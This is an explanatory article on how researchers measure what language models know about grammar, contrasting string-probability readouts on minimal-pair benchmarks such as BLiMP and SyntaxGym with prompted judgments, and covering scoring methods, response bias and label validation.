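# Stated judgments and internal probabilities in language models

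## Two ways to find out what a language model knows

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Training on very large amounts of text sets those probabilities, and a chatbot such as ChatGPT uses them to choose each word of its replies. Researchers want to find out what a model has learned from this training, for example about English grammar, which events are plausible, or which statements are true. They can read the probabilities directly, or they can ask the model a question and score its reply. The two methods often give different results for the same model.

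*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compares the two methods using the unfinished sentence "The keys to the cabinet". In standard English the next verb should be "are", to agree with "keys", but a model that had only learned to match a verb to the nearest noun would favor "is". In the first test, the researcher gives the model only those five words and compares the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word. In the second, the researcher writes a prompt that introduces a sentence, gives the same five words and asks, "What word is most likely to come next?" The model passes either test if it gives "are" the higher probability.

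A *probability readout* measures what a model knows from its probabilities, without asking it anything. Papers also call this the "direct" method. A *prompted judgment* is a model's reply to a question about a sentence or an answer. It is also called a "metalinguistic" judgment when the question is about language.

The two methods may give different results. Hu and Levy point out that a model that performed the prompted task perfectly would give "is" and "are" exactly the same probabilities after the prompt as after the bare fragment. But a model computes its probabilities from all the preceding text, which the prompt changes. The prompted judgment also relies on next-word probabilities, but the model has to do more to get them right. It must process the question, apply what it has learned about agreement to a sentence quoted inside the question, and turn the result into an answer. Psychologists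 call such extra requirements *auxiliary task demands*, meaning abilities that a test requires besides the one it is meant to measure.

### Tokens, string probability and surprisal

"Word" has been a simplification so far. Models work with *tokens*, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is often a single token, while an unusual surname may take several. At each position the network computes a score z for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

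P(token | context) = exp(z of that token) / sum of exp(z) over the whole vocabulary

The vertical bar means "given", so the expression is the probability of a token given the text before it. This probability is the basic output of a language model, and everything else in a probability readout comes from it.

To get the probability of a whole sentence, one multiplies. The *string probability* of a sequence of tokens w₁ to wₙ is

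P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Suppose a model gives "The" a probability of 0.05 at the start of a text, "keys" 0.001 after "The", and "are" 0.1 after "The keys". Multiplying these gives the string "The keys are" a probability of 0.000005. A string of a hundred tokens with a probability of 0.1 each would have a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. Researchers therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The natural logarithms of the three probabilities above are −3.0, −6.9 and −2.3, which add up to a log probability of −12.2 for the string.

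Log probabilities are never positive, so many papers flip the sign and report *surprisal*, the negative log probability of a token or a string. Less probable tokens and strings have higher surprisal. With base-two logarithms, surprisal is measured in bits, so a token with probability one half has a surprisal of 1 bit and a token with probability one eighth has a surprisal of 3 bits. If a model gave "are" a probability of 0.2 after "The keys to the cabinet" and "is" a probability of 0.05, the surprisals would be about 2.3 and 4.3 bits. The 2-bit difference means that "are" is four times as probable as "is" under the model.

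The same subtraction works on complete sentences. "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" has the same first five words as the version with "is", and the contributions of those words cancel out. The remaining difference in log probability comes from the verb and from how probable the rest of the words are after it.

### Base models and instruction-tuned models

The probabilities also depend on how a model was trained. A *base model* is trained only to predict text. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, because questions often come in lists in the text it learned from. An *instruction-tuned model* is a base model trained further to follow requests. Of the three OpenAI models in Hu and Levy's experiments, text-curie-001 was essentially a plain text predictor, text-davinci-002 had additional training on examples (supervised fine-tuning), and text-davinci-003 had additional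 reinforcement learning, which rewards some replies over others. The three models were not all the same size, so differences between them cannot be attributed to tuning alone.

Instruction tuning trains a model to answer questions, which should improve its prompted judgments. It also shifts the model's probabilities from those of text in general toward those of a good reply, so a readout from a tuned model may be a less pure record of what the model learned in pretraining. Hu and Levy mostly found readouts at least as good as prompted judgments, but experiments from 2025 and 2026 often find that prompted judgments are better in large instruction-tuned models.

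### Grammatical, acceptable, probable

It is also unclear whether the tests are supposed to measure *grammaticality*, which is conformity to the rules of a language, or *acceptability*, which is how good a sentence seems to a speaker. Speakers respond to more than rules. "The rat that the cat that the dog chased bit died" breaks no rule of English, but most readers get lost in it because they have to hold three unfinished clauses in memory. "More people have been to Russia than I have" sounds fine until one tries to work out what it means. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, assume that native speakers' judgments vary with both how well formed a sentence is and how plausible its meaning is.

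A sentence's probability is different from its grammaticality. In Noam Chomsky's classic example from 1957, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" was a very improbable string when he coined it, but English speakers find it more grammatical than "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". Some linguistic theories hold that an ideal grammar would give every ungrammatical string a probability of zero. A language model gives every string some probability, and Hu and colleagues argue that this is desirable because people often write ungrammatical sentences, which the model has to process. Researchers therefore seldom ask whether the probability of a single sentence is high or low. They compare the probabilities of the two sentences in a *minimal pair*, which differ in one controlled respect that makes one acceptable and the other not, such as "is" or "are" after the same five words.

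Prompts can blur these distinctions without anyone noticing. Hu and Levy ask models for the most likely next word in one experiment and whether a sentence is "a good sentence of English" in another. Other researchers ask whether a sentence is grammatical. A person might reasonably answer these questions differently about the same string, and so might a model. A reply that looks wrong as a judgment of grammaticality may be a fair answer to a question about acceptability.

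### Why a judgment can be wrong

If a model answers "is" when asked about the keys and the cabinet, it may not know subject-verb agreement. A model knows agreement, in the sense that matters for these experiments, if something in it reliably separates the right verb from the wrong one across many sentences, including sentences it has never encountered. This kind of knowledge need not involve anything like conscious understanding.

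A model may also have the knowledge but fail to report it. Hu and colleagues imagine a model whose training text never contained the word "grammatical". It would have learned as much about the structure of English as any other model, but it could not answer the question "Is this sentence grammatical?" They think prompting systematically underestimates what models know about grammar, for reasons like this. Hu and Levy relate the gap to an old distinction in linguistics between competence, what a speaker knows, and performance, what the speaker manages to do with that knowledge on a given occasion. They propose treating a model's string probabilities as its competence and its replies to prompts as its performance.

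A less obvious possibility is that the model holds two separate bodies of knowledge. Besides ordinary sentences, its training text contains a great deal of discussion of sentences, such as grammar guides, corrected homework and arguments over usage. A model could learn from ordinary sentences which verb follows "The keys to the cabinet", and learn from the discussion how people answer questions about verbs, without connecting the two. Its judgments would then not draw on its probabilities. A wrong judgment would not be a distorted report of them, and even a correct one would not be evidence about them.

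Any of these accounts could explain why a model fails a prompt, so Hu and Levy conclude that negative results from prompts alone cannot establish that a model lacks a piece of linguistic knowledge.

There is good evidence that a model lacks some knowledge when its probabilities favor the wrong sentences in well-controlled minimal pairs, it also answers incorrectly when prompted in several different wordings, and researchers find nothing inside the network that separates good sentences from bad ones. This evidence is not proof, because a better test might still reveal the knowledge.

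In a failure of report, the readout should be correct on items where the prompted judgment is wrong, and the judgments should improve when the researcher makes the question easier without giving away any grammar, for instance by using plainer wording. The pattern of mistakes is also informative. A model that answers "yes" to every sentence shows a *response bias*, a tendency to give the same reply whatever the item, which reveals very little about its knowledge of agreement.

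Separate bodies of knowledge are harder to detect because both methods may score well, so their results have to be compared item by item. If judgments draw on the model's probabilities, they should be most reliable where the margin between "are" and "is" is widest, and they should follow the model's own margins more closely than those of a different but similar model. If they do not, the two methods should fail on different items, and further training should be able to change one without changing the other. A correct judgment alongside a wrong readout counts particularly against the idea that the model fails to report what it knows, since there seems to have been nothing correct to report. This result is not decisive, because probability also depends on things other than grammar, such as how common a word is, and these can make a readout wrong even when the model has the knowledge.

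The answer may also differ from one model to the next, or from verb agreement to some rarer construction in the same model.

### Verdicts without probabilities

People increasingly rely on what language models state. They ask a chatbot whether a sentence or an answer is correct and see only its judgment. When that judgment is wrong, rewording the question may help if the model has the relevant knowledge and failed to report it, but not if the model lacks the knowledge. Users need the model's internal probabilities to tell which is the case, and these are hard or impossible to get for many closed models, which outsiders can reach only through a company's interface.

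Hu and Levy left ChatGPT and GPT-4 out of their experiments because OpenAI's interface did not return token probabilities for its chat models. In 2023, two days before a conference accepted their paper, OpenAI also stopped letting users get log probabilities for arbitrary tokens from gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

OpenAI has since offered more limited access. According to *Create chat completion*, the reference page for OpenAI's chat interface, as it stood in October 2026, developers can request log probabilities for the tokens that a model writes, with up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, though support differs between models. Researchers can use these to compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" in a reply, but they cannot do the readout described above, because the option does not cover text that the researcher supplies, and the model receives the five words about the keys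 as a message in a conversation instead of as bare text.

Log probabilities are often unavailable for the newest models. In November 2026, OpenAI told developers in its guide *Using GPT-6* to drop requests for log probabilities unless they set "reasoning effort" to "none". That setting controls how much hidden working a model generates before it replies. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept "none", but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so those two return no log probabilities. According to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol also reject "none", so they return no log probabilities either if the same condition applies to them. In the thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* on OpenAI's developer forum, one contributor traces the restriction back to o1-preview, the company's first reasoning model.

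Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a layer that lets software written for OpenAI's interface run on Claude models. In October 2026, this layer ignored requests for log probabilities and always returned the field for them empty. Anthropic intends the layer mainly for testing, and the page does not cover whether its native interface provides log probabilities.

If a model's weights (the numerical settings that training produces) are published, anyone with the hardware to run it can read the full set of probabilities at every position in any text. Hu and Levy urged researchers to develop and use such models for this purpose. An outside researcher studying GPT-6 Astra can collect thousands of prompted judgments but has no string probabilities to compare them with.

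## Scoring sentences by the probability a model gives them

Most probability readouts of grammatical knowledge follow the same procedure. A researcher builds a minimal pair, adds up the log probabilities of the tokens in each sentence, and subtracts one total from the other. If the acceptable sentence has the higher total, the pair counts as a hit. With LP for a sentence's total log probability, g for the acceptable sentence and b for the unacceptable one, White and Arase (2026), in *FreqBLiMP*, set the calculation out like this:

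ΔLP = LP(g) − LP(b)

Accuracy = number of pairs with ΔLP above zero / number of all pairs

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The pair "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim" comes from *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), the most widely used collection of such pairs. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Token | Probability in "The cats annoy Tim." | Natural log | Probability in "The cats annoys Tim." | Natural log |
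|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.05 | −3.0 | 0.05 | −3.0 |
| cats | 0.001 | −6.9 | 0.001 | −6.9 |
| annoy / annoys | 0.0004 | −7.8 | 0.0001 | −9.2 |
| Tim | 0.0002 | −8.5 | 0.0003 | −8.1 |
| . | 0.3 | −1.2 | 0.3 | −1.2 |
| Total | | −27.4 | | −28.4 |

The difference is 1.0, so the pair is a hit. The verb makes the acceptable sentence four times as probable, but "Tim" reduces that advantage because it is one and a half times as probable after "annoys". If "Tim" were five times as probable after "annoys", the pair would be a miss, even though the model would still give the right verb the higher probability.

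The second sentence is needed for comparison because no fixed probability cut-off can identify all the grammatical sentences. English has infinitely many of them, and their probabilities cannot add up to more than one, so some will fall below any cut-off above zero.

### From one verb to whole sentences

The method was first applied to single words. In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) took sentences from Wikipedia, cut each one off just before a present-tense verb, and compared the probabilities a language model gave to the verb's singular and plural forms. The model was an LSTM, a type of network that reads text one word at a time and was standard before the transformers behind today's chatbots. It gave the wrong form a higher probability in 6.78% of the sentences.

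That error rate is higher than the 4.2% of a network that Linzen and colleagues trained to guess the verb's number from only the preceding common nouns. Most sentences are easy, since the subject often stands right next to its verb. In the hardest sentences, with several nouns of the wrong number between subject and verb, the language model did worse than chance. An LSTM trained to predict the verb's number erred in only 0.83% of sentences overall, and Linzen and colleagues concluded that learning to predict words was not enough to learn agreement. This conclusion soon looked too strong. In 2018, according to *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020), Gulordava and colleagues found that LSTMs trained only on word prediction chose the right form with high accuracy in English, Hebrew, Italian and Russian.

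Comparing the probabilities of two forms of a word works only if the words before it show which form is correct. Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, give a case where this fails. "No students have ever lived here" is grammatical and "Most students have ever lived here" is not, because "ever" needs a negative word such as "no" earlier in the sentence. Words like "ever" and "any" are called negative polarity items. The two sentences differ only in their first word, and either word could begin a grammatical sentence, so Marvin and Linzen compared the probabilities of the complete sentences.

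They also built their sentences from templates instead of taking them from existing text, where difficult constructions are rare and hard to control. One template was "the" plus a singular noun plus a singular verb. They listed the words that could fill each slot and generated every combination, which produced about 350,000 pairs. Their LSTM scored 94% on simple agreement but 50%, or chance, on pairs like "The farmer that the parents love swims" and "The farmer that the parents love swim". People choosing the better sentence of each pair scored 96% on simple agreement and 85% on the harder pairs.

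The pairs with "ever" exposed a weakness of whole-sentence scoring. A 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the four before it, got only 6% of the simple pairs right. Marvin and Linzen suspect that "no students" is a rarer opening than "most students", which gave the acceptable sentence a lower probability from the start. The LSTM got 40% right. Its word-by-word probabilities suggested that it did favor the acceptable sentence at "ever", but by too little to offset the less probable opening.

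### BLiMP

Warstadt and colleagues extended the template method to much more of English grammar. BLiMP, short for Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs. Each set, which they call a paradigm, tests one specific contrast, and the paradigms fall into 12 broader phenomena. Some of these are:

| Phenomenon | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner-noun agreement | Rachelle had bought that chair. | Rachelle had bought that chairs. |
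| Argument structure | Rose wasn't disturbing Mark. | Rose wasn't boasting Mark. |
| Binding | Carlos said that Lori helped him. | Carlos said that Lori helped himself. |
| Island effects | Which bikes is John fixing? | Which is John fixing bikes? |
| Quantifiers | No boy knew fewer than six guys. | No boy knew at most six guys. |

Linguists wrote a template for each paradigm, and a program filled it from a vocabulary of more than 3,000 items. Each item is labeled for properties such as number, animacy and the kinds of object a verb takes, and the program uses these labels to avoid nonsensical sentences. The sentences in a pair have the same number of vocabulary items and differ in at most one item or in word order.

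The program still produces oddities such as "Sam ran around some glaciers". Warstadt and colleagues argue that these do little harm, because the two sentences in each pair are equally odd. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) is more critical, faulting the templates for producing implausible meanings and sentences that are too similar in structure. If the sentences are that similar, a thousand pairs from one template are a weaker test than a thousand independent pairs would be.

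A 5-gram model scored 61.2% on BLiMP, and GPT-2, the best model in the original experiments, scored 81.5%. A model can score well on a paradigm for the wrong reason. Four paradigms test whether a model connects a word like "what" to the gap it leaves later in the sentence, as in "Brett knew what many waiters find", where "find" has no object. The models mostly succeeded when the unacceptable sentence lacked a gap it needed, and failed when it contained a gap it should not have. A model that had learned the link between "what" and its gap should succeed in both cases. Warstadt and colleagues therefore advise drawing conclusions about a rule only from several paradigms that test it in different ways.

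### SyntaxGym

*SyntaxGym* (Gauthier, Hu and colleagues, 2020) is a website and a set of tools for running grammatical tests on language models, and it builds such cross-checks into the scoring of every item. It divides each sentence into regions, such as the subject or the main verb, and compares surprisal only in the region that matters. One item about agreement has four versions: "The farmer near the clerks" followed by "knows" or "know", and "The farmers near the clerk" followed by "know" or "knows". A model passes only if the correct verb has lower surprisal than the wrong one for both the singular and the plural subject. A model that always favored singular verbs would get half of these comparisons right but fail every item.

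*A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (Hu, Gauthier and colleagues, 2020) describes 34 sets of tests in this format, and guessing would pass only about 25% of the items. Some sets test effects that a single pair cannot capture. In "The child kicked in the chaos found her way back home", readers tend to take "kicked" as the main verb and stumble at "found". Replacing "kicked" with "forgotten" or writing "who was kicked" prevents this. A model passes if each change lowers the surprisal of "found", and if replacing the verb makes less difference when "who was" is already there.

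Most of the sets contain only 20 to 30 items, because people write them by hand. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) notes that such small samples can hide modest differences between models, and argues that some SyntaxGym tests of gaps score a sentence too early. For example, "I know what the lion devoured the gazelle" looks wrong, but adding "with" at the end makes it grammatical. Since the sentence can still be completed correctly after "the gazelle", a model that processes text from left to right should not be expected to treat those words as an error.

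### Other ways to score a pair

For some of the BLiMP pairs, Warstadt and colleagues could compare whole-sentence scoring with two ways of scoring only the critical word. When the sentences share their opening but differ in the critical word, the first method compares the probabilities of "eats" and "eat" after "The cat". When the openings differ but the critical word is the same, the second compares the probability of "eats" after "The cat" with its probability after "The cats". Neither method scores the words after the critical word.

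The methods gave similar averages across paradigms but sometimes differed on a single phenomenon. Transformer-XL did much worse on agreement when the whole sentence was scored, which suggests that irrelevant words at the end often reversed a correct preference at the verb. GPT-2 did better on binding, the rules for words like "himself", with whole-sentence scoring. A low score on one phenomenon may therefore not mean that the model lacks the relevant knowledge, and it is worth checking the model's preference at the critical word before drawing that conclusion.

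The BLiMP test in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large suite of benchmarks, compares the average log probability per token instead of the total. This can change which sentence scores higher when the sentences have different numbers of tokens. For example, a ten-token sentence with a total of −30 has a higher total than an eleven-token sentence with −31, but a lower average (−3.0 versus −2.8). A later section covers the larger problem of how length and word frequency affect these scores.

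Models such as BERT need a different calculation. They learn by filling in masked words using the text on both sides, so they have no left-to-right probabilities to multiply. Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, mask each token in turn, take the log probability of the correct token given all the others, and add up the results:

PLL(s) = sum over all positions i of log P(wᵢ | all the other tokens of s)

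This is the *pseudo-log-likelihood*, which *Trained on 100 million words and still in shape* (2023) credits to Wang and Cho. It is "pseudo" because the token probabilities do not multiply to the probability of the sentence, since each token helps to predict its neighbors and is also predicted from them. The score still works well for ranking sentences. Salazar and colleagues report gains of about ten points over GPT-2 on BLiMP's island effects and negative polarity items.

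The main flaw of masking one token at a time is that it overrates words the tokenizer splits into pieces. When one piece of a rare surname is masked, the remaining pieces make it easy to predict, so the name gets a high score even if the model would rarely have predicted the whole name. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, correct this by also masking the later pieces of the same word. Using their formula changed results even on BLiMP, where the sentences in a pair are nearly identical.

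In the most recent variant, White and Arase, following 2025 work by Ide and colleagues, place each sentence after the words "The following sentence is grammatically acceptable" and compute the log probability as before. The added words are the same for both sentences, so their own probability cancels out in the comparison, leaving the probability of each sentence given those words. This is meant to make the score depend more on grammar and less on how natural or expected the sentence's wording is. The method is still a probability readout because the model answers no question, but, as in prompting, the input states what is being judged. Unlike scoring the sentence alone, it requires the model to interpret "grammatically acceptable" correctly.

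### Where the labels come from

A hit means the model agrees with the benchmark about which sentence is acceptable, so the score's accuracy depends on the labels being right. In BLiMP the labels come from the linguists' templates. To check them, Warstadt and colleagues showed twenty native speakers five pairs from each paradigm, and the speakers had to pick the better sentence in each pair. The majority agreed with the label on 96.4% of the pairs, while individuals agreed 88.6% of the time. Warstadt and colleagues dropped two further paradigms because the majority rejected too many of the labels.

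Such checks take time and money, and speakers of some languages are hard to recruit. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, tested whether language models could do the checking instead. They used 348 BLiMP pairs, each judged by about 20 people, and 1,693 pairs from a Quebec French benchmark, each judged by 12 native speakers. In 19 of the English pairs and 112 of the French ones, no more than half of the people chose the sentence labeled acceptable. A validator should flag such pairs, though they may not be faulty, since dialects differ.

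Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna each checked every pair twice, once by forced choice and once by rating each sentence separately from 1 to 5. In the forced choice on BLiMP, the models agreed with the human majority on 93.7% to 95.3% of the pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But they caught only 9% to 20% of the pairs whose labels people had rejected, while a single human judge caught 47%. A validator that nearly always agrees with the label looks accurate on a benchmark where most labels are right. Ratings caught more of the rejected pairs but also raised many false alarms. With only 19 rejected pairs in English, these detection rates are rough, and the planned comparison between the best model and a panel of three people was inconclusive.

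The effect on test scores is clearer. Tang and Qu used total log probability to score all the pairs with ten smaller open models. Among pairs whose labels people supported, the open models' accuracy was 18.9 points lower on those flagged by Gemini's ratings than on the rest. Deleting every flagged pair raised average accuracy by 5.6 points, but deleting the same number at random left it unchanged. In one French pair, 92% of the judges preferred "matériaux" to "médiums" as the word for a painter's materials. All three models flagged the pair in both formats, and only two of the ten open models gave the sentence with "matériaux" the higher probability. A benchmark builder who trusted the flags would have deleted a valid item that most of the open models fail.

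Pairs that a single human judge flagged were 13.7 points harder than average for the open models, so part of the gap comes from pairs that are difficult for anyone. The gap was larger for pairs the models flagged, in both formats. Tang and Qu repeated the test on 756 Dutch pairs with a procedure fixed in advance and found a gap of 13.4 points, though the comparison with human flags was mostly inconclusive. The ranking of the ten open models hardly changed under any filter, so the problem mainly affects absolute scores.

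The validators gave prompted judgments and the open models gave string probabilities, but both tended to go wrong on the same pairs. Tang and Qu suspect that they share preferences because they learned from similar text, though the data cannot confirm this. The two methods can therefore agree across different models without any model using its own probabilities to make its judgments. Tang and Qu recommend that benchmark builders send flagged pairs to human judges instead of deleting them.

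## Asking a model for a judgment and scoring its reply

Tang and Qu's validators flagged different pairs when they rated sentences one at a time than when they chose between them. The form of the question can change a prompted judgment, and so can the way a researcher turns the reply into a score. Most prompts take one of these forms:

| Form | Example | Possible replies |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no judgment | Is this sentence grammatical? "The keys to the cabinet is on the table." | Yes, No |
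| Rating | How acceptable is this sentence, from 1 to 9? "The keys to the cabinet is on the table." | 1 to 9 |
| Forced choice | Which sentence is better? 1: "The keys to the cabinet are on the table." 2: "The keys to the cabinet is on the table." | 1, 2 |

### What the model has to do

A yes/no question about whether a sentence is grammatical places auxiliary demands on a model before it can apply its knowledge of agreement and reply "yes" or "no". The model must separate the question from the sentence being judged, although it receives both as one stretch of text and the question is itself a grammatical sentence. It must also connect the word "grammatical" with the right property, rather than with truth, politeness or plausibility.

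A yes/no judgment also requires a boundary between good and bad sentences. Two speakers could rank a hundred sentences in the same order and still disagree about where the bad ones begin. A scale from 1 to 9 requires eight such boundaries. A forced choice requires none, but the model has to compare two sentences and keep track of which number labels which sentence.

The wording of the prompt matters too. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, used five forced-choice prompts and three that show a single sentence. Some use the words "grammatical" or "acceptable". One asks only which is the "better English sentence", which even a model that had never seen the word "grammatical" might be able to answer. Others avoid technical terms by asking which sentence the model would be more likely to produce, but that is a question about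 the model rather than about English.

All eight prompts require the model to reply "1" or "2". In the single-sentence prompts, "1" stands for "grammatical" and "2" for "ungrammatical", so the model also has to follow an arbitrary code. Song and colleagues ran each prompt a second time with the code reversed.

### From reply to score

The simplest method is to let the model write its reply and read off the answer. It works with any chatbot, including those that return no probabilities, and it measures what a user would see. But it discards information, because a "yes" that the model gave a probability of 0.51 counts the same as one with 0.99. The result also depends on how the program picks each token. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) compared models' answers with people's answers to a values survey. Always taking the most probable token gave different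 results from random sampling, and short answers matched people's less well than answers that followed written reasoning.

If the probabilities are available, the researcher can compare "Yes" and "No" as the next token after the prompt:

score = log P(Yes | prompt) − log P(No | prompt)

A positive score counts as "yes", which is the same as using a cut-off of 0.5 once the two probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. Many tokenizers have separate tokens for "Yes" with and without a space in front, so careful researchers add up the variants' probabilities first. *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning about fables, points out that when the most probable token is one of the labels, this method gives the same answer as letting the model write with the randomness turned off.

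This score is still a prompted judgment, because the probabilities belong to the replies and not to the sentence itself.

Ratings have a problem of their own, which Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, call heaping. They asked models to rate political texts from 1 to 9, for instance on how negative a campaign advertisement was, and the ratings bunched on a few numbers. Llama-3.3-70B gave most of the advertisements either a 1 or an 8. One remedy is to average the numbers on the scale, weighting each by its probability:

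rating = sum of (n × P(n | prompt)) / sum of P(n | prompt), for n from 1 to 9

If a model gives 6 a probability of 0.6, 7 a probability of 0.3 and 8 a probability of 0.1, its written rating is 6 but its weighted rating, the probability-weighted average, is 6.5. Weighted ratings can separate two texts that would both get a written 6. In Licht and colleagues' tests on political texts, forced choices between texts produced better measurements than written ratings did, and weighted ratings were better still. Averaging helps less when a model puts nearly all its probability on one number, which the larger Llama model tended to do. Political texts are very different from minimal pairs, so the ranking of methods may differ for grammar. A later section covers a similar kind of rating, in which a model states its confidence as a number.

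### Averaging over both orders

In a forced choice, a model may favor whichever sentence comes first, or simply the label "1". If the researcher always put the good sentence first, a model that replied "1" to everything would score 100%. Song and colleagues therefore present each pair twice. Prompt p₁ has the good sentence in first place and prompt p₂ has it in second place, and the score is

ΔMeta = ½ × [ (log P("1" | p₁) − log P("2" | p₁)) + (log P("2" | p₂) − log P("1" | p₂)) ]

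Each pair of round brackets measures how strongly the model favors the number that stands for the good sentence. A positive average counts as a correct judgment, and its size shows how strong the preference is.

Suppose a model gives "1" a probability of 0.9 and "2" a probability of 0.1 when the good sentence comes first. When the good sentence comes second, it gives "1" a probability of 0.6 and "2" a probability of 0.4. Its written answer would be "1" both times, so it would be right once and wrong once. The log ratio of the right answer's probability to the wrong answer's is log(0.9/0.1), or 2.2, in the first order and log(0.4/0.6), or −0.4, in the second. The average is positive, at 0.9, so the model's probabilities favor the good sentence overall.

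The formula works because the bias enters the two brackets with opposite signs. If d is the preference for the good sentence and b is the bias toward "1", the first bracket equals d + b and the second equals d − b, so their average is d. In the example, b is 1.3, which is larger than d, so the written answer never changed. The bias cancels completely only if it is equally strong in both orders. The formula also cannot show whether the model favors the label "1" or the first position, because the label "1" always comes first.

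### Response bias and the cut-off

Response bias can distort the score more when the judgment is yes/no, because there is no second order to average over. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 for every good sentence and 0.7 for every bad one, and half the sentences are good. With a cut-off at 0.5, the model accepts every sentence and scores 50%, the same as guessing. If the researcher instead compares the probability of "yes" for the two sentences in each minimal pair, the good sentence always has the higher probability and the model scores 100%.

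Moving the cut-off to 0.8 would also give 100%, but only someone who can see the probabilities would know to do that. A user who asks this model about one sentence at a time gets "yes" every time.

Comparison within pairs can also make a model look better than it is, because a model can rank the two sentences of a pair correctly without having a usable standard for single sentences. Suppose the probabilities of "yes" are 0.95 and 0.90 for the good and bad sentences of one pair, and 0.60 and 0.55 for those of another. The model gets both pairs right, but no single cut-off classifies all four sentences correctly, because the bad sentence in the first pair has a higher probability than the good sentence in the second.

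Two studies may both report accuracy on yes/no questions but measure it differently. Song and colleagues' single-sentence prompts look like ordinary yes/no questions, but the researchers score them by subtracting the result for the bad sentence from the result for the good one. Their figures are therefore not comparable with a count of correct "yes" and "no" replies.

### Measuring the bias

In 2025, Bhatt and Ivanova, in *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, measured how far real models lean toward one reply. They tested 16 open models from four families (Falcon, Qwen, MPT and OLMo), half of them base models and half instruction-tuned. One set of 2,100 questions covered everyday knowledge, such as "Does an iguana bask in the sun?" and the same question about a trolley. A second set of 2,056 questions supplied a sentence of context first: "Chao is making Yan's job easier.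 Is Chao helping Yan?" In both sets, "yes" was the right answer to half the questions. They defined bias as

bias = (number of "yes" replies − number of "no" replies) / number of questions

The result ranges from −1 (a model that always replies "no") to +1 (a model that always replies "yes"). The invented model above would score +1.

The models were biased, but not consistently toward "yes". With no instructions or examples, all four families leaned toward "yes" on the everyday questions, while MPT, Qwen and OLMo leaned toward "no" on the questions with context. Adding a one-line instruction and two worked examples reversed the MPT models' lean on the everyday questions. Instruction-tuned models were less biased on average than their base versions. People tend to say "yes" regardless of the facts, and Bhatt and Ivanova take the models' mixed results as a sign that the human habit comes more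 from social pressure than from the statistics of language.

They then tried to remove the bias in two ways. The "generic" correction subtracts the log probabilities of "Yes" and "No" at the start of a text, before any question, from their log probabilities after the question. On the everyday questions with examples, this removed only about 56% of the average bias, but on the questions with context and examples, it reversed the bias and left it about as large as before.

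The "specific" correction computes the average log probability of each answer, "Yes" and "No", over 80% of the test questions. It then shifts the scores on the remaining 20% by the amount that would make those two averages equal. This amounts to moving the cut-off. For the invented model, the cut-off would move to about 0.82 and accuracy would rise from 50% to 100%.

In the real models, the specific correction brought the bias close to zero but raised average accuracy by only 1.4% to 7.2% of its previous value, so the bias was hiding a modest amount of knowledge on these questions. The method also relies on the researcher knowing that half the right answers are "yes". If most of the sentences in a test were good, an accurate model would look biased, and the correction would make it less accurate.

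A bias found with one set of questions may not carry over to another. Dentella and colleagues (2023) reported a yes bias in grammaticality judgments, which a later section covers, while *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) concluded that five models lean toward "no" in English whatever "no" means. Braun asked about legal texts in several ways, for example whether a clause was "valid" or "void", whether it was valid, and whether the model disagreed that it was valid. Asking the plain yes/no question instead of naming both options increased answers equivalent to the second option by 31% to 203%.

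Braun's counts for the last wording show the opposite. In the neutral format, Llama-3.1-8B picked the first option 2,915 times and the second 479 times. Consistent answers would therefore have included 2,915 "no" replies when it was asked whether it disagreed with the first option, but it replied "no" 1,390 times. Braun treats this as an increase because he compares it with the 479 choices of the second option, although "no" now stands for the first. All five models replied "no" less often than they had picked the first option in the neutral format. The neutral question always listed the options in the same order, so a preference for the first option could explain the results without any bias toward "no".

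### When the first token is not the answer

Reading the probabilities of "Yes" or "A" assumes that the model's next token will be its answer. But chatbots often begin with something else, such as "Sure", or decline to answer. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave six chat models multiple-choice questions and compared the option letter with the highest first-token probability to the choice in the written reply. On survey questions about public issues, the two differed in as many as 66.2% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model, partly because it refused to answer some questions.

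The same problem lowered scores on MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge. Even when told to give only a single letter, the smallest Llama 2 model wrote an answer that differed from its first-token choice on 51.4% of the questions. It scored 41.0% by its written answers and 34.9% by its first tokens. Mixtral followed the instruction better. Its written answer and first-token choice differed on 9.0% of the questions, and its two scores were almost identical. An example in the prompt could also distort the first token. After a sample question that ended in "Answer: C", the largest Llama 2 model's first-token choice was "C" about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly.

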